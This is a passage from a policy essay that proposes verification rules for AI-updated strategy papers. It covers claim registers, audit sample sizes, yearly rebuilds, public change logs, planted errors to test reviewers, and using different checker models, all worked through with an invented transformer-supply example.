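The evidence for these rules is uneven. Zhang and colleagues tested itemised edits against full rewrites, and Kaliutau tested the checklist. No study seems to have tested a claim register or a yearly rebuild on a policy paper, or tested all nine rules together.

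### One claim through three updates

The claim register has one row for each claim, giving its wording, source passage, certainty, date, and every change made to it. In this invented example, the delivery claim in the transformer paper is C-14. Its row also lists two claims that depend on it, C-31 (the number of spare transformers) and C-52 (the budget).

| Date | Wording of C-14 | Saved passage | Certainty and scope | New entry in the history |
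|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, first version | In a 2025 survey of four manufacturers, delivery took 18 to 24 months. | 2025 survey, page 12: "18 to 24 months" | Range reported by four companies | Added from the 2025 survey |
| April, first update | No change | No change | No change | Rejected "Delivery takes 18 to 24 months", which drops the survey without new evidence |
| July, second update | In a 2026 survey of four manufacturers, delivery took 30 months on average. | 2026 survey, page 9: "average of 30 months" | Average reported by four companies | Replaced the 2025 figure and recalculated C-31 and C-52 |
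| October, third update | In a 2026 survey of four manufacturers, delivery took 27 months on average. | 2026 survey, page 9, corrected: "average of 27 months" | Average reported by four companies | Publisher corrected its figure; recalculated C-31 and C-52 |

The model had no new evidence in April, so the claim stayed as it was. The rejected wording is still in the history, so if the model proposes it again in May, the checker can see why it failed.

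In July, the claim's wording, number and source changed, but its identifier stayed the same because the claim is still about current delivery time. Keeping the identifier avoids the fault in Grokipedia's log, which identified edits by the text a user had highlighted. If the 2025 figure is still needed in the paper to show a trend, it gets a new row. The list of dependent claims also guards against compounding errors.

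A whole-page comparison like Chen and Bao's could easily miss the October correction. The MetaRigor system by Xie and colleagues stores each passage with its source, its location and a hash, a short string calculated from the text. Even a one-character change almost always produces a different hash. An ordinary script could recalculate the hash of the passage on page 9 at each update and alert the checker if the hash changes.

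Xie and colleagues also let MetaRigor leave a result unresolved when sources conflict or the information is insufficient. The ministry's register should do the same. If two good surveys in July had given averages of 20 and 30 months, the row should have listed both, and the paper should have reported the disagreement. A model that had to supply one number might have chosen one arbitrarily or averaged two surveys that measured different things.

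### How many claims to audit

The method that put a limit on AutoAnalysis's error rate can also show how large an audit the ministry needs. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the chance that n random checks find no errors at that rate, 0.99ⁿ, has to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor therefore needs 299 checks that find no errors. An auditor who notices only 60% of errors, as in the earlier planted-error example, needs a larger sample.

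| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks if the auditor notices every error | Clean checks if the auditor notices 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 |

The 1% limit is a judgment call, since experts haven't agreed on an acceptable error rate. One argument for it is that if a recommendation depends on ten independent claims, the chance that all ten are correct is about 90% at a 1% error rate, but only about 60% at 5%.

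The transformer paper has only 200 claims, so no one can check 299 different claims in one version. A small paper needs fewer checks, because each one leaves fewer unchecked claims that could be wrong. If three of the 200 claims (1.5%) were wrong, a random sample of 126 would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

The ministry could instead check 25 random claims a month, or 300 a year. A year with no errors would suggest that the average error rate across the monthly versions is at most about 1%. The count should restart whenever the model changes, because the old checks are weak evidence about the new model's work. If the auditor finds one error, the ministry needs 473 checks in total rather than 299, with no second error, to reach the same conclusion.

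Monthly samples can also catch a severe failure quickly. If a bad update damaged 20 of the 200 claims, a sample of 25 would miss all of them only about 6% of the time. A sample could easily miss a smaller failure, so analysts should also check each claim that directly supports a recommendation whenever that claim changes.

### Rebuilding the paper without the old text

Once a year, the ministry could have a model write the paper again from the question, the saved sources and a new search. The model would not see the old paper or the wording in the register. Cheng and colleagues found that models follow the reasoning in an earlier wrong answer even after a warning, so telling the model to ignore the old paper would not be enough.

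Analysts should use the rebuilt paper to test the old one rather than automatically replace it, because the reports that Martin and Van Durme's system wrote from scratch missed most of the new facts. They would compare the two papers, recheck the evidence wherever the papers differ, and record each correction as an ordinary edit.

The earlier damage model gives a rough estimate of the benefit of rebuilding. With 1% damage and 5% repair per update, a 200-claim paper updated monthly would have about 17 damaged claims after a year. A rebuild that exposed 80% of them would leave three or four, though real rates may be very different.

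Rebuilding the paper won't reveal every old error. If the trade newsletter that copied the ministry's mistake is among the saved sources, the new paper may repeat the mistake. The register should mark sources that took their information from the paper, and the ministry should leave them out of the rebuild. Using a different model would also help if the usual one keeps misreading the same table.

### What outside readers should see

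The public log should show the old and new wording of each claim, the reason for the change and the evidence. It should record separately whether an edit was accepted and whether the edited words are still in the paper. Outsiders also need permission to keep copies, since the ministry could otherwise alter the log as well as the paper.

A ministry can't publish everything. The transformer paper might rely on confidential interviews with suppliers, or include the price at which the ministry would start buying. The public log could then record the date and that a confidential source changed the claim, and an independent auditor could check the full entry.

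A separate program should report when updates have stopped, because a broken updater may fail to report its own failure. If no update finishes on time, the program would show the date of the last successful one at the top of the paper. After three missed intervals, the cut-off researchers have proposed for living reviews, it would label the paper as no longer maintained.

An update can also finish on time but find nothing, for example because a search tool has lost access to a database. The monthly test, which checks whether one known new fact reaches the paper, would catch some of these failures. The program could show the same notice whenever the test fails.

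### What the standard would cost

One objection is that these rules use up the time AI was supposed to save. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a claim, review an edit, plant and score an error, or settle a difference.

| Task | Amount in the first year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check the first register | 200 claims | 33 |
| Review edits | 20 a month | 40 |
| Audit random claims | 25 a month | 50 |
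| Plant and score errors | 100 | 17 |
| Compare the yearly rebuild | 60 differences | 10 |
| Total | | 150 |

That is about four weeks of one analyst's work, falling to about three in later years. The estimate leaves out software and the time to correct mistakes. Ten minutes would also be too short for a claim that rests on a complicated study.

Following these standards would cost the ministry little compared with the $5 million it would save just by avoiding the mistaken early purchase in the steel-shortage example. A small organisation with no large purchase to make might reasonably keep full records only for the claims behind its main recommendations. If even that took too much time, it could publish a dated paper without promising to update it.

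### When reviewers approve without reading

A person who sees 20 harmless edits every month may start approving them without reading them. The record would then show human oversight that hadn't happened. RAISE's requirement for human verification doesn't prevent this, because a signature looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the text.

Planted errors can test the reviewer as well as the software. Suppose each month's batch of 20 edits includes two planted errors, and an attentive reviewer catches 80% of planted errors. That reviewer would miss both in a given month only 4% of the time, and all four over two months about 0.2% of the time. A reviewer who keeps missing them probably isn't reading the edits or has too many to read. The ministry should tell reviewers that it plants errors, and it should use code to remove them all before publication.

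Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a single person screening abstracts wrongly excludes 13% of relevant studies, and suggest that AI could act as a second reviewer in rapid reviews. In a strategy paper, the model and the person should record their decisions independently, because the second check may add very little if the person sees the model's approval first.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

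A separate checker may miss the writing model's errors. Xie and colleagues tested how much a second model helps by having two models independently select studies for reviews. Each pair's score combined the share of eligible studies found with the share of selected studies that were eligible. When judging full texts, GPT-5.6 Luna paired with DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 76%, compared with 71% for Luna paired with itself and 59% for DeepSeek paired with itself.

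This supports using different models, but the gain over the better same-model pair was only five points in a single test. Gorbett and colleagues found no consistent benefit from changing model families.

In Kaliutau's experiment, Gemma reworded the passages and was also one of the four models that judged them. It was the most lenient judge, even with the checklist. A model may well be too lenient when it judges its own work, but Gemma was also the most lenient on passages it had not reworded, where only the planted words had changed, so it may simply be a weak checker.

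A second model therefore shouldn't be the only safeguard. Ordinary code can compare numbers, dates and saved passages without a language model's biases. The checker can also extract the answer from the source before it receives the writer's claim. The human audit should include claims that both models approved.

### When the rules slow necessary changes

The rules could also make the paper too hard to change. An edit needs evidence and has to pass several checks, while an old claim stays by default. Missed updates may already be the most common fault, and this imbalance could cause more of them. Even a good checker may reject sound edits. If it rejected a tenth of 20 sound edits a month, two of them would be delayed.

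ODNI warns in ICD 203 against letting earlier judgments unduly constrain analysis when new developments call for a change. The register can support this by giving each claim a date by which someone must confirm it. The delivery time might need confirmation every six months, and the country's population every two years. When the date passes, the paper would mark the claim as overdue, so keeping a claim would require evidence too.

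Some changes can't wait for all the checks. If a large manufacturer closed overnight, the ministry would need to warn its planners that morning. Under ICD 206, analysts can issue a report without complete sourcing in a crisis, but they must reissue it with the sources as soon as feasible and within 30 days. An urgent edit to the transformer paper could go out with the label "not yet checked" and a deadline for the check. Until someone checked it, the edit could prompt a warning or a pause in buying, but the model could not use it to recalculate the stockpile or the budget.
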